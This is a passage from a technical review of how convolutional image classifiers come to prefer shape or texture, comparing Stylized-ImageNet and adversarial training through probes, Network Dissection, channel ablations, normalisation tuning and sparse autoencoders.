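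Hermann and colleagues saw something similar in the answers of Inception-ResNet v2, another CNN trained on photographs. They tested it on the cue-conflict images throughout training, and its share of texture answers peaked very early and then declined. Ordinary training therefore moves a network somewhat away from texture, but not enough to make it prefer shape.

### Recovering the object's outline

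Islam and colleagues tested whether the information in the units is good enough to outline the object, which counting units doesn't show. They trained read-out modules, each made of one or three small convolutional layers, on a frozen network's activations. One module learns to mark which pixels belong to any object, and a separate one learns to classify every pixel. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

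The table shows results for ResNet-50's last stage. The modules were trained on ordinary photographs, and the last two columns give their results on stylised ones. Islam and colleagues include an untrained network as a lower limit and a network trained end to end for the task as an upper limit.

| Network | Photographs: object or background | Photographs: class of each pixel | Stylised: object or background | Stylised: class of each pixel |
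|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 58.0 | 6.0 | | |
| IN | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| SIN | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Shape-ResNet | 77.8 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 9.0 |
| Trained end to end | 82.2 | 68.1 | | |

The ordinary network has a strong texture bias, but it holds nearly enough information to outline objects in photographs as well as a network trained to do so. The SIN-trained network has many more shape units but does worse on photographs, so having more shape units does not mean a network encodes shape more completely.

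On stylised pictures the order reverses, but even the SIN-trained network loses 16 points on outlines and half its score on classes. In one example, it correctly classifies a stylised picture as a bird, but the read-out recovers only part of the bird's silhouette and labels only some of those pixels "bird". Islam and colleagues infer that shape-biased networks don't classify by the entire shape. This fits the anagram and odd-one-out tests, which found little sensitivity to an object's overall arrangement.

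Part of the loss may come from the read-outs, which were not trained on activations from stylised pictures. Later networks handle a similar change much better. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes on natural images and tested them on objects whose regions had been refilled with random textures or colours. It reports overlap scores between 91 and 96 on the same scale for several pretrained transformers, including BEiT-3, CLIP and DINOv3. Filling a region with a flat texture leaves a cleaner edge than AdaIN does, so the gap between the two studies overstates the progress.

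In the ordinary network, read-outs with one-layer modules scored 44.7 for marking objects in stage 1, then 52.7, 59.6 and 70.8 in the next three stages, and 70.6 in stage 5. The score for naming the class of each pixel was 10.9 in stage 3, 33.9 in stage 4 and 50.9 in stage 5. The network can thus separate an object from its background one stage before it can reliably identify the object. Combining stages 2 to 5 raised the score for marking objects to 77.3, probably because the earlier stages keep a finer grid of positions.

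The last stage of the untrained network scored 48.0 with a one-layer module, more than the 44.7 for stage 1 of the trained network, so training isn't needed to explain the "surprising amount of shape information" that Islam and colleagues find in stage 1. After 10 epochs on ImageNet, a frozen network supported an outline score of 77.1, which is 97% of the final 79.4. Measured from the untrained network's score of 58.0, the first 10 epochs supplied about 89% of the improvement, so shape still appears early, but the 97% figure overstates how much was learned by then.

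### Shape in networks that answer by texture

Hermann and colleagues used a simpler probe on the cue-conflict images. They froze AlexNet and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet photographs with central crops, and fitted linear classifiers to the activations of single layers. One classifier predicted each image's shape category and another its texture category, with 16 categories for each, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. They held out some of the source objects and textures for testing, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising particular ones.

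| Layer of the frozen network | Shape decoded (%) | Texture decoded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer after pooling | 77.9 | 65.6 |
| ResNet-50, last layer before averaging over positions | 66.2 | 80.9 |

The same ResNet-50 gave the shape category for only 15.7% of these images and the texture category for 44.9%, even though a probe could recover the shape of two in three from its activations. The two shape figures aren't strictly comparable, because the probe chooses among 16 categories and trains on cue-conflict images, whereas the network's classifier learned 1,000 classes from photographs. But these differences can't entirely explain such a large gap.

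The network also loses shape information in its last layers. In ResNet-50, the probe's accuracy for shape fell after the network averaged each channel over all positions. In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture in every convolutional layer, but it became harder to decode in the fully connected layers, while texture became easier. Islam and colleagues also estimate a drop at this stage of AlexNet, with the shape share falling from 21.7% after the last pooling step to 18.0% in the final hidden layer. In the SIN-trained AlexNet, the share rises slightly between the same two points, from 25.4% to 26.0%, which suggests that retraining on stylised pictures works partly by preserving shape information that ordinary training loses.

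Hermann and colleagues also analysed the activations without a trained probe and found that shape plays a small part in them. They gave each cue-conflict image the label of its nearest neighbours in the last layer before the classifier, leaving out images made from the same source pictures. In an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 v2, a slightly different version of the network, the neighbours shared only the texture for 60.5% of images and only the shape for 4.3%. Shape is present in such a layer, and a trained probe can find and amplify a faint signal, but shape accounts for little of the distance between images.

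### Two answers about texture and depth

The methods give contradictory results on where texture lies. Islam and colleagues estimate that the texture share of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet falls from 35.0% in the first convolutional layer to 24.5% in the fifth, but Hermann and colleagues found with a probe that texture becomes easier to decode over the same layers.

A test that used no probe supports the probe's result. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, used 5,640 texture photographs that people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped" and "woven". They computed Gram matrices at five depths in 12 ImageNet-trained CNNs, clustered the photographs into 47 groups by those matrices, and measured how much information the groups gave about the human classes. This information rose with depth in most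 networks, reaching at most about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits.

The most likely explanation is that the methods measure different kinds of texture information. A unit in the first layer responds to colour, brightness and fine edges. The texture applied to a picture determines nearly all of these, so the unit's responses correlate strongly across pairs of images that share a texture. This makes the unit sensitive to one particular photograph of bark, but recognising bark in a new photograph takes combinations of features that only later layers compute. The estimate measures sensitivity to the particular photograph, while the probe and the clusters measure something closer to recognition of bark in general.

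Shape pairs have the same problem. Both pictures come from one photograph, so they share its background and composition as well as the object's outline. A unit that tracked the horizon would therefore count as encoding shape. The 2022 paper notes that the estimate would also pick up colour if the two pictures shared it.

### Whether the units matter

Islam and colleagues tested whether a read-out needs the units with the highest mutual information for shape. They kept only a top percentage of either the shape units or the texture units and trained new read-outs on those. The texture units gave better segmentations in the ordinary network, while the shape units did in the SIN-trained network. This is the study's best evidence that the ranking reflects a real property of the units, because which set did better depended on the training data.

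The reverse test, which removes the top units and leaves the trained read-out unchanged, gave much less clear results. The intact SIN-trained network scored 76.4 for outlines and 53.7 for classes.

| Removed from the SIN-trained network | Object or background | Class of each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Top 300 shape units | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| Top 300 texture units | 55.0 | 27.9 |
| Top 300 residual units | 62.3 | 30.1 |

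Removing shape units lowered class scores slightly more than removing texture units did, but it lowered outline scores less, even though Islam and colleagues use "shape" to mean outlines. When only 100 units were removed, removing shape units and removing residual units had nearly the same effect, leaving class scores of 37.1 and 37.3. Islam and colleagues also argue that the SIN-trained network depends on shape units more than the ordinary one does, because its scores fall further. However, the starting scores match a one-layer read-out for the ordinary network and a three-layer read-out for the SIN-trained one, so the larger fall could come from the different read-outs.

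Both tests also measure how well a new module can segment an object, a task neither network was trained for, and they don't involve the network's own classifier. A layer may hold an elephant's outline that the classifier ignores, as happened in Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50, and a probe may fail only because it is too simple to extract information in the form the layer holds it. Showing that a network answers "cat" because of particular shape units requires switching those units off and checking whether its answer changes.

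## What individual filters and units detect after retraining

The most direct way to find out what a filter detects is to look at its weights. This works in the first layer, where each weight multiplies the red, green or blue value of one pixel, so a researcher can draw the filter as a small colour picture. A filter with a dark band beside a light one responds to edges at the same angle as the bands.

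### First-layer filters

Mummadi and colleagues plotted the first-layer filters of three ResNet-18 networks, one trained on photographs, one on stylised photographs and one on edge maps. The filters of the edge-trained network looked most like Gabor filters, a standard model of an edge detector. A Gabor filter is a pattern of parallel light and dark bands that fade towards the sides. The edge-trained network's filters also had no colour, because an edge map has identical red, green and blue values.

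Mummadi and colleagues froze the first layers of the stylised and edge-trained networks before adding photographs to the training, so those layers had learned only from altered pictures. This gave more shape bias than training every layer.

The drawings loosely support their conclusion that the edge-trained network extracts shape in the form of edges, but not that it bases its decisions on that shape. An edge detector responds to a zebra's stripes as readily as to the line of its back, and a first-layer filter covers too few pixels to distinguish the two. Ordinary networks also have edge detectors. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) found units in ResNets that respond to lines at particular angles, and others that respond to contrasts between opposing colours.

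A network also doesn't need Gabor-like filters to use contours. When Mummadi and colleagues tested the three networks on edge maps of their validation pictures, the photograph-trained network classified 18.5% correctly and the edge-trained one 77.9%. The stylised network classified 48.6% correctly, although it had never trained on an edge map and its filters looked less like edge detectors. Much of the conversion of edges into shapes must therefore happen in the later layers.

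### How Network Dissection labels a unit

A filter in a deeper layer takes its input from other channels, so drawing its weights doesn't produce a meaningful picture. Network Dissection (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead compares the parts of an image where a unit responds with the parts that people have labelled. It uses Broden, a collection of images with labels for about 1,400 concepts in six categories: objects, parts, scenes, textures, colours and materials.

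The method first finds a threshold that the unit's responses exceed at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It then enlarges the unit's map to the size of each picture and keeps the area above the threshold, M<sub>k</sub> for unit k. For each concept c, it compares this area with the area people gave that label, L<sub>c</sub>. The overlap score, intersection over union (IoU), is

IoU<sub>k,c</sub> = Σ |M<sub>k</sub> ∩ L<sub>c</sub>| / Σ |M<sub>k</sub> ∪ L<sub>c</sub>|

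The sums run over all pictures with at least one label from the same category as c. If a unit is active over 300 pixels, people marked 500 pixels as "dog", and 100 pixels are in both areas, the union is 300 + 500 − 100 = 700 pixels and the IoU is 100 / 700, or about 0.14.

*Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* counts a unit as a detector of a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, only the one with the highest score counts. The threshold is low, since two areas of equal size reach it by sharing about 8% of their pixels.

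Texture labels in particular can appear after very little training. MIT CSAIL, which hosts the Network Dissection project, has published results for a single layer of 384 units at several points in training. After what appear to be only nine training steps, 55 units passed the threshold, and many of them counted as detectors of "chequered" texture, with scores of 0.05 or 0.06. At a later point, 101 units passed, and their labels covered 38 concepts instead of 10, including "wheel" and "bicycle".

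### The units of the SIN-trained network

Chen and colleagues applied Network Dissection to ResNet-50 networks that had been trained differently. They examined 3,904 channels, from the first convolutional layer and the outputs of the four stages that follow, and labeled each with the concept it matched best.

The SIN-trained network has more colour detectors than the ordinary network (which has 127), more texture detectors, and fewer object and part detectors. The network fine-tuned on photographs has fewer texture detectors than the SIN-trained one and more object and part detectors, so the mix of detectors shifts back along with the preference for texture. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on ImageNet photographs produces more high-level features, such as object detectors, while training on pictures with distorted textures produces more generic, low-level ones.

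The fine-tuned network is probably Shape-ResNet, which never trained on stylised images alone, so some of its object detectors may have survived from the ordinary network instead of disappearing and coming back.

The object detectors may also be missing for a reason unrelated to shape. Network Dissection tests units mainly on photographs, and the SIN-trained network classifies photographs much less accurately than the ordinary one. If a unit locates dogs less reliably in photographs, its IoU for "dog" falls, and a texture may become its best match. The SIN+IN network could help separate the two explanations, because it has a raised shape bias and nearly the ordinary network's accuracy, but Chen and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

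### Adversarial training as a second route

Most of Chen and colleagues' study concerns networks that became shape-biased without any stylised pictures. Adversarial training minimises the network's error on the most misleading version of each photograph that an algorithm can find:

min<sub>θ</sub> E [ max<sub>Δ</sub> L(θ, x + Δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a photograph, y is its label, L is the error and Δ is the change to the pixels. Chen and colleagues limited the size of Δ, the square root of the sum of its squared values, to 3. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of size 3 spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture would alter each value by about 2 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

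Adversarial training raised the average shape bias of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 from about 25% to 67%. The table also includes two ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, which uses ordinary and adversarial pictures together.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Limit on pixel changes | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | none | 22.2 | 76.1 |
| Photographs and adversarial pictures | 1 | 31.8 | 77.3 |
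| Photographs and adversarial pictures | 5 | 36.9 | 77.0 |
| Adversarial pictures | 3 | 70.4 | 57.9 |

The third network was trained with larger pixel changes than the fourth but has about half its shape bias, so leaving out ordinary photographs seems to matter more than the size of the changes. The same pattern appears in stylised training, where the network trained on SIN+IN has less than half the shape bias of the one trained on SIN alone.

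The exact scores depend on the version of the study. An earlier version, *Intriguing generalization and simplicity of adversarially trained neural networks* (Agarwal, Chen and Nguyen, 2020), reported 81% for the adversarially trained networks and 17% for the ordinary ones. It used all 1,280 cue-conflict images, including the 80 in which shape and texture agree, but 80 images are too few to explain the whole difference between versions. The adversarially trained networks scored higher in both versions, and Zhang and Zhu (2019) had already found in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* that adversarial training reduces texture bias.

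The results of other tests are consistent with the cue-conflict scores. Chen and colleagues took photographs that both the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified correctly. When they reduced the objects to silhouettes, which removes texture, the adversarially trained network recognised 22.3% of them, against 4.0% for the ordinary one. When they shuffled patches of the photographs, which damages shape, the adversarially trained network classified 34.5% correctly, against 58.0% for the ordinary one.

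### Simpler units and smoother filters

Adversarial training changes the unit labels in the same direction as stylised training. In GoogLeNet, the number of colour detectors rose by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, while object detectors fell by 20% and part detectors by 26%. In AlexNet, colour detectors rose by 117% and texture detectors by 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. The changes were often larger in later layers. Agarwal and colleagues counted 73 texture detectors in AlexNet's last convolutional layer after ordinary training and 133 after adversarial training.

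Chen and colleagues estimate that 10% to 15% of units moved from high-level to low-level features. The estimate comes from comparing totals for two separately trained networks, not from following particular units through training. Following a unit can be informative when one network starts from another's weights. MIT CSAIL describes a "dog" detector that became a "waterfall" detector when researchers retrained an object-recognition network to recognise scenes.

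The remaining object detectors also changed. The adversarially trained AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors, 13 fewer cat detectors and 11 fewer person detectors than the ordinary one, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Units also matched fewer concepts, with an average of 22.4 scoring at least 0.01 per unit, down from 26.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that this leaves an attacker fewer inputs that could mislead the network. They report these changes only for adversarial training, so it is unknown whether the SIN-trained network changed in the same way.

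The filters became smoother in most cases. Chen and colleagues measured total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights and is therefore high for a jagged filter. Its mean fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50 it rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, although the first-layer filters were smoother. AlexNet's first-layer edge detectors also changed from coloured to mostly black and white. This resembles the edge-trained network of Mummadi and colleagues, but here the training images were in colour.

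Chen and colleagues propose that smooth filters block fine noise before it reaches the rest of the network. When they added random noise to photographs, the first-layer maps of the adversarially trained AlexNet stayed almost as smooth as before, while those of the ordinary AlexNet became rougher. But accuracy on noisy images supports the idea only for AlexNet. With Gaussian noise, Agarwal and colleagues measured 22.0% accuracy for the adversarially trained AlexNet and 11.4% for the ordinary one. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 33.3% to 18.7% in GoogLeNet and from 29.0% to 24.5% in ResNet-50, so smoother first-layer filters alone don't make a network resistant to noise.

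### Switching off one channel at a time

A unit's label describes where it responds, but not whether the network uses it to recognise shapes or textures. To find out, Chen and colleagues set one channel at a time to zero and gave the network the cue-conflict images again. A channel's shape score is the number of images the network had classified by shape and now classifies differently. Its texture score is the same count for images the network had classified by texture.

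Unit 19 in the fourth convolutional layer of the ordinary AlexNet is labelled "spiralled", a texture, with an IoU of 0.057. The photographs that activate it most show circular things such as car wheels and clocks. The unit supports both shape-based and texture-based answers. Without it, AlexNet changed its answer on 18 images that it had classified by shape, including clocks and cars. One of them had the shape of a clock and the texture of a bicycle. AlexNet also changed its answer on 22 images that it had classified by texture, among them reddish-pink cars, birds and chairs.

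The table compares it with two other units from the study.

| Unit | Label | IoU | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AlexNet, layer 4, unit 19 | spiralled | 0.057 | 18 | 22 |
| Ordinary AlexNet, layer 5, unit 221 | cobwebbed | 0.054 | 3 | 17 |
| Adversarially trained AlexNet, layer 5, unit 110 | banded | 0.041 | 17 | 19 |

The "cobwebbed" unit helps AlexNet recognise animals by their fur and has little effect on shape answers. The "banded" unit helps it recognise knives and bottles by both shape and texture. Both units have texture labels and similar IoU scores, so you can't tell from the label or the score what the network uses a unit for.

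Units with a texture label had an average texture score almost twice their average shape score in the ordinary AlexNet, while the two scores were about equal in the adversarially trained AlexNet. Chen and colleagues conclude that the ordinary network's texture units are strongly texture-biased and that the adversarially trained network's units are generalists that detect low-level features.

However, the scores are raw counts, and the two networks start with different numbers of texture and shape answers. The ordinary AlexNet gives about 2.8 times as many texture answers as shape answers, but its texture score is only twice its shape score, so removing a texture unit disrupts a larger fraction of its shape answers. The adversarially trained AlexNet has equal scores but gives 1.9 times as many shape answers as texture answers, so it loses a larger fraction of its texture answers.

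Unit 19 illustrates this. AlexNet gave between 177 and 231 shape answers, so the 18 it lost are about 8 to 10% of them, while the 22 lost texture answers are only 3 to 5% of the total. This may be because a network's less common answers tend to win by narrower margins, so almost any damage can change them. The scores may therefore measure how fragile an answer is as well as what a unit contributes to it.

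Chen and colleagues ran these ablations on ordinary and adversarially trained networks but report none for the SIN-trained one. The two kinds of shape-biased network have similar unit labels, but this doesn't show that the SIN-trained network uses its extra texture detectors as the adversarially trained one does.

### Why a shape-biased network can have more texture units

A network that relies less on texture can still have more units counted as texture detectors, largely because of how units are labelled. None of Broden's six categories is shape, so a unit that responds to a curve, a corner or a single contour gets the nearest available label. Circle detectors are labelled "spiralled", and detectors of parallel edges are labelled "striped" or "banded". In the adversarially trained AlexNet, the best "striped" units respond to plain edges in the first layer, vertical bars in the second, and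 grids and zebras in the fifth. Chen and colleagues recommend extending the label set with patterns such as single lines and silhouettes.

The missing category could also reconcile these counts with the estimate from image pairs, which found fewer texture units in the last stage of the SIN-trained network. A unit that responds to a contour in any painted style would count towards shape in that estimate, because its response persists when the texture changes, but Network Dissection could still label it "striped". Nobody appears to have checked whether the units counted towards shape are the same ones that Network Dissection labels as textures.

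A second difficulty is that each unit has only one label. The "spiralled" unit responds to wheels and clocks, but its label names neither. Chen and colleagues found that an average AlexNet unit matches more than 20 concepts at the lower threshold of 0.01, so a small change in the scores can switch a unit's label from "wheel" to "spiralled" even when what it detects stays much the same.

Counting labels unit by unit also assumes that single channels are the right things to count. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer, which replaces its channels with weighted mixtures of them without losing information. The mixtures supported classification equally well, but far fewer of them matched a concept, which suggests that individual channels are special. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found exceptions in ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, and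 inside the residual blocks of ResNet-50 (the groups of layers it is built from), where the share of units with a recognisable concept tended to rise as the channels were mixed.

More recent methods look for concepts in combinations of channels, and the number of texture detectors they find depends heavily on the method. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) compares several of these methods on Inception-v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and labels the combinations with the same six categories. Principal component analysis, which picks the combinations whose values vary most, gave 291 concept detectors, including 155 for textures and 58 for objects. The paper's own method, run without concept labels, gave 953, including 55 for textures and 763 for objects.

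## New features or new weights on old ones

Retraining could shift a ResNet-50 from classifying by texture to classifying by shape in three ways. It could change the convolutional filters so that some channels respond to contours that no channel detected before. Alternatively, the filters from ImageNet training could already be good enough, and retraining would only change how much each channel counts as its response passes through the network. Or retraining could change only the last layer's weights, which turn the 2,048 channel averages into class scores.

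Researchers can test these accounts by freezing part of the network and retraining the rest. If only the classifier changes, training a new one on the old features should produce the full shape bias of 81%. If the balance between channels changes, adjusting the strength of each channel should be enough, even with every filter frozen. If the network needs new filters, freezing the old ones should prevent most of the shift, and the retrained network should contain features that the ordinary network lacks. Each account may be partly right.

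The layer-by-layer estimates are evidence against the view that retraining changes only the classifier, because the last stage of the SIN-trained network responds differently from that of the ordinary one. But they don't show how far a new classifier alone could shift the answers.

### Retraining only the classifier

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports a direct test. The researchers froze all but the final layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 and replaced that layer with a new one, trained either on stylised pictures alone or on stylised pictures and photographs together. The table compares the results with those of the 2019 networks, in percentages. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-C.

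| Trained part | Training pictures | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | IN | 21.4 | 76.0 | 39.8 |
| Final layer only | SIN | 34.0 | 65.1 | 36.7 |
| Whole network | SIN | 81.4 | 60.3 | 38.1 |
| Final layer only | SIN+IN | 30.6 | 74.5 | 40.7 |
| Whole network | SIN+IN | 34.7 | 74.6 | 45.7 |

With only stylised pictures, training a new classifier raised shape bias by 12.6 points and full retraining raised it by 60.0, so the classifier accounts for about a fifth of the shift. With both stylised and ordinary pictures, the new classifier accounts for 9.2 of the 13.3 points, or about 69%. A new classifier on old features can therefore come close to the modest shape bias of the SIN+IN network, but not to the 81% of the SIN-trained network. The SIN+IN network may still have reached its shape bias in a different way, since its last stage had changed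 too.

Full training on both sets raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 5.9 points, while the new classifier raised it by only 0.9. The new classifier therefore produced most of the extra shape bias but little of the extra robustness, which is further evidence that the two have different causes.

The researchers also argue that the last layer largely determines shape bias, because Shape-ResNet does better than the ordinary network on unusual pictures but has the same preference for texture. The last layer is only part of the explanation, since fine-tuning on photographs also moved the activations of Shape-ResNet's last stage back towards texture. A new classifier also can't use all the shape information that Hermann and colleagues could decode, because the averaging step before it loses some of it.

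### Freezing the filters and tuning the normalisation

Mummadi and colleagues tested the reweighting account by leaving every filter alone and changing only the normalisation layers. These layers follow the convolutions. They bring the responses to a standard mean and spread, then apply two learned numbers per channel, a scale γ and a shift β:

y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

The network then sets negative values to zero. Suppose a channel's standardised responses at four positions are −1, 0, 0.5 and 2. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the next layer receives 0, 0, 0.5 and 2. With β = −1 it receives 0, 0, 0 and 1, and with β = 1 it receives 0, 1, 1.5 and 3. The scale γ amplifies or weakens the channel's responses, and the shift β sets the threshold below which they become zero. A ResNet-18 has about 9,600 of these scales and shifts among its 11.7 million weights, or less than 0.1%.

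Mummadi and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 trained on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. They tuned its scales and shifts on stylised pictures, then tested it on the cue-conflict images. Of these images, 400 have a shape from one of the 20 classes, and 100 of those 400 also have a texture from one of the 20.

| Network | Shape answers (of 400) | Texture answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs | 63 | 39 |
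| The same, with only scales and shifts tuned on SIN | 130 | 13 |
| All weights trained on SIN, then on SIN+IN | 144 | 2 |

Tuning added 67 shape answers, and full training gave 81 more than the photograph-trained network. Tuning thus produced 83% of full training's gain in shape answers and, by the same calculation, 70% of its drop in texture answers. It also raised accuracy on stylised pictures from 42% to 68%. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that CNNs trained on ordinary photographs do learn shape-based features "but assign little weight to them".

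The 83% is probably too high. The fully trained network used equal numbers of stylised pictures and photographs in its second 75 epochs, whereas the tuned network adapted to stylised pictures alone. Texture helps in classifying photographs, so a network trained to the end on stylised pictures alone might well give more than 144 shape answers. The counts also come from a small network with 20 dissimilar classes, such as king penguin and teapot. Telling these apart may take much less shape information than distinguishing 1,000 classes, so the share could be lower for the 2019 ResNet-50.

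### Why two numbers per channel matter so much

AdaIN, the method behind Stylized-ImageNet, has the same form as the normalisation formula, with a painting's mean and spread in place of β and γ. Style transfer therefore alters the kind of statistics that normalisation layers control. A stylised photograph shifts and stretches a network's channels away from their training values. Tuning γ and β could help just by correcting for that change.

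Mummadi and colleagues' tests with corrupted pictures suggest that such correction is part of the explanation. Tuning the scales and shifts on blurred pictures raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 43.0% to 77.3%, and tuning them on pictures with speckle noise raised accuracy on those from 61.3% to 82.7%. Neither corruption replaces one object's texture with another's, so the tuning must be able to help in ways unrelated to a choice between shape and texture.

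Correction is probably only part of the explanation. After tuning, the scales and shifts are the same for every picture, but the style varies from one stylised picture to the next. The scales and shifts can therefore cancel what the paintings have in common, but not what is particular to each one. Tuning should also favour channels that stay reliable whatever the painting, and those are more likely to respond to contours than to textures such as fur.

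Frozen filters can still produce new features, which is a harder problem for the reweighting account. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze all the filters of various ResNets at their random starting values and trained only the scales and shifts. A 200-layer network reached 32% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.5%. Training the final layer as well raised accuracy to 57%, while training the final layer alone gave 2.7%. Random filters contain no ready-made detectors of wheels or ears. The scales and shifts created useful features because each filter sums the previous layer's channels, so turning some of them down changes what the filter responds to. In these networks, training effectively switched off between a quarter and a half of all channels.

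The normalisation experiment therefore shows that filters learned from ordinary photographs are enough to support a large shift towards shape. It doesn't show that the network already had complete shape features that only needed more weight. Running the same tuning on a network with random filters would help to distinguish these possibilities, because if the ImageNet-trained network gave more shape answers than the random one, the difference would be due to what its filters had learned from photographs.

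*Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) reports that a trained CNN becomes more shape-biased, without further training, if it keeps only its strongest responses and sets the rest to zero. This supports reweighting. In texture synthesis experiments, the strongest responses carried more of an image's structure and the others more of its texture. A negative shift β also removes weak responses, so normalisation tuning may work partly in this way. Training with the operation in place raised shape bias further, so the old weights do not account for the whole effect.

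### Curve detectors and the circuit behind them

If reweighting is part of the explanation, networks trained on photographs must already contain features that follow contours. The best-documented examples are the curve detectors of InceptionV1 (which Geirhos and colleagues call GoogLeNet), each of which responds to curves at a particular orientation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes them as probably the best-characterised units in the network, thanks to studies that Cammarata and colleagues published in 2020 and 2021. Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves of many orientations and radii and recorded the units' responses.

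A circuit explains such a unit by its weights as well as by the pictures that activate it. In a simplified, invented example, a unit detects the top of a circle, which consists of a rising edge, a level edge and a falling edge from left to right. The unit has a weight of +1 for each of these edges in its proper place. It has a weight of −1 for a falling edge on the left and for a rising edge on the right, which belong to the bottom of a circle. The top of a circle scores 3, and the bottom scores 1 − 2 = −1, which the network sets to zero. Anyone who reads these weights can predict the unit's response to a curve it has never received and check the prediction by changing a single weight.

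GoogLeNet has contour detectors, but its shape bias was only 31% in the 2019 test, so having these detectors does not make a network classify by shape. A curve is only part of an object's shape, and curves also occur in textures such as scales and cobblestones. Still, a network with curve detectors has some of the parts it would need to follow an outline, and retraining would not have to build them from scratch.

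### Features spread over several units

The curve detectors do not cover every orientation, and some units respond to two quite different curves. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing each feature as a combination of units. Suppose curve A activates units 1 and 2 equally and curve B activates only unit 1. Curve A might then give the responses (2, 2) and curve B (2, 0). Unit 1 responds equally to both curves, but the two responses together distinguish them.

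A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such combinations. It rewrites the responses x of a layer at one position as

x ≈ b + Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(x) d<sub>i</sub>

where d<sub>i</sub> is the combination of units that stands for feature i, f<sub>i</sub>(x) is the strength of the feature in this picture, and b is a constant. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the strengths, so that only a few features are active at once. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, using ImageNet photographs. In the layer with the curve detectors, the autoencoder had eight features for every unit.

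Some of the resulting features matched known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in between that no single unit covered. One unit that responds to two curves split into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. The leftover shrank as Gorton increased the penalty, which suggests that it was a flaw of the method. Gorton says these examples seem typical but gives no systematic count.

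Another of Gorton's examples is more relevant to retraining. A unit in the same layer responds to boundaries, and more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and a feature for boundaries of fur. If networks commonly mix contour and texture in this way, retraining could strengthen the first feature and weaken the second while the unit kept responding to boundaries. A count of shape units and texture units would then miss the change.

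Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, measured how much separation such counts can miss. They used pictures that share a scene but differ in artistic style, and others that share a style but differ in scene. They tried to divide a network's final features into a content part, where pictures with the same scene lie close together, and a style part, where pictures with the same style lie close together. The method could assign whole units to one part or the other, rotate the features first, or apply a more general linear mixture.

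The table shows, for a Swin transformer, how many times more often a picture's 99 nearest neighbours shared its style in the style part than in the content part. It also shows how many times more often they shared its content in the content part than in the style part. A value of 1 means no separation.

| Way of dividing the features | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning whole units | 1.10 | 1.02 |
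| Rotating first | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| General linear mixture | 16.08 | 5.26 |

Individual units in this network hardly separate content from style, but mixtures of units separate them well. On the 2019 cue-conflict images, the content part also followed shape and the style part followed texture. ResNets were the main exception, because all three methods had difficulty finding neighbours with the same style in them. The finding may therefore not carry over to the SIN-trained ResNet-50, and most research on stylised training uses ResNets. Saha and colleagues measured only which pictures lie close together in the networks. They suggest removing the content part and checking whether object recognition fails, but have not done so.

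### Matching features between two networks

To count the new features, researchers would have to match the features of a SIN-trained network to those of an ordinary one and see which have no match. No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have done this, although researchers have compared other pairs of vision networks feature by feature.

The simplest method compares filters by their weights. Kihara and colleagues used it on their ResNet-34 networks, including two trained with predictions from an event-camera network. For each filter in one network, they found the most similar filter in the same layer of another, then averaged the similarities over the layer. In the first layer, every pair of networks scored between 0.53 and 0.58. In the next group of layers, the two event-trained networks scored 0.161 with each other, compared with 0.135 to 0.144 for the other pairs. The difference then narrowed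 and disappeared in the last two groups. They conclude that event data mainly changes the early layers.

This conclusion is doubtful. First-layer filters act on red, green and blue in every network, but later filters act on the channels of the layer before them. Separately trained networks number those channels in unrelated ways unless they start from the same random weights, so the scores may compare weights that apply to different channels and could miss a difference in deep layers. Kihara and colleagues also left their SIN+IN network out of this comparison.

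Comparing weights directly makes more sense when one network starts from the other's trained weights. Each channel then starts as a copy of the same-numbered channel in the original network, so the difference between their weights shows how much each filter changed, but not what effect the change had.

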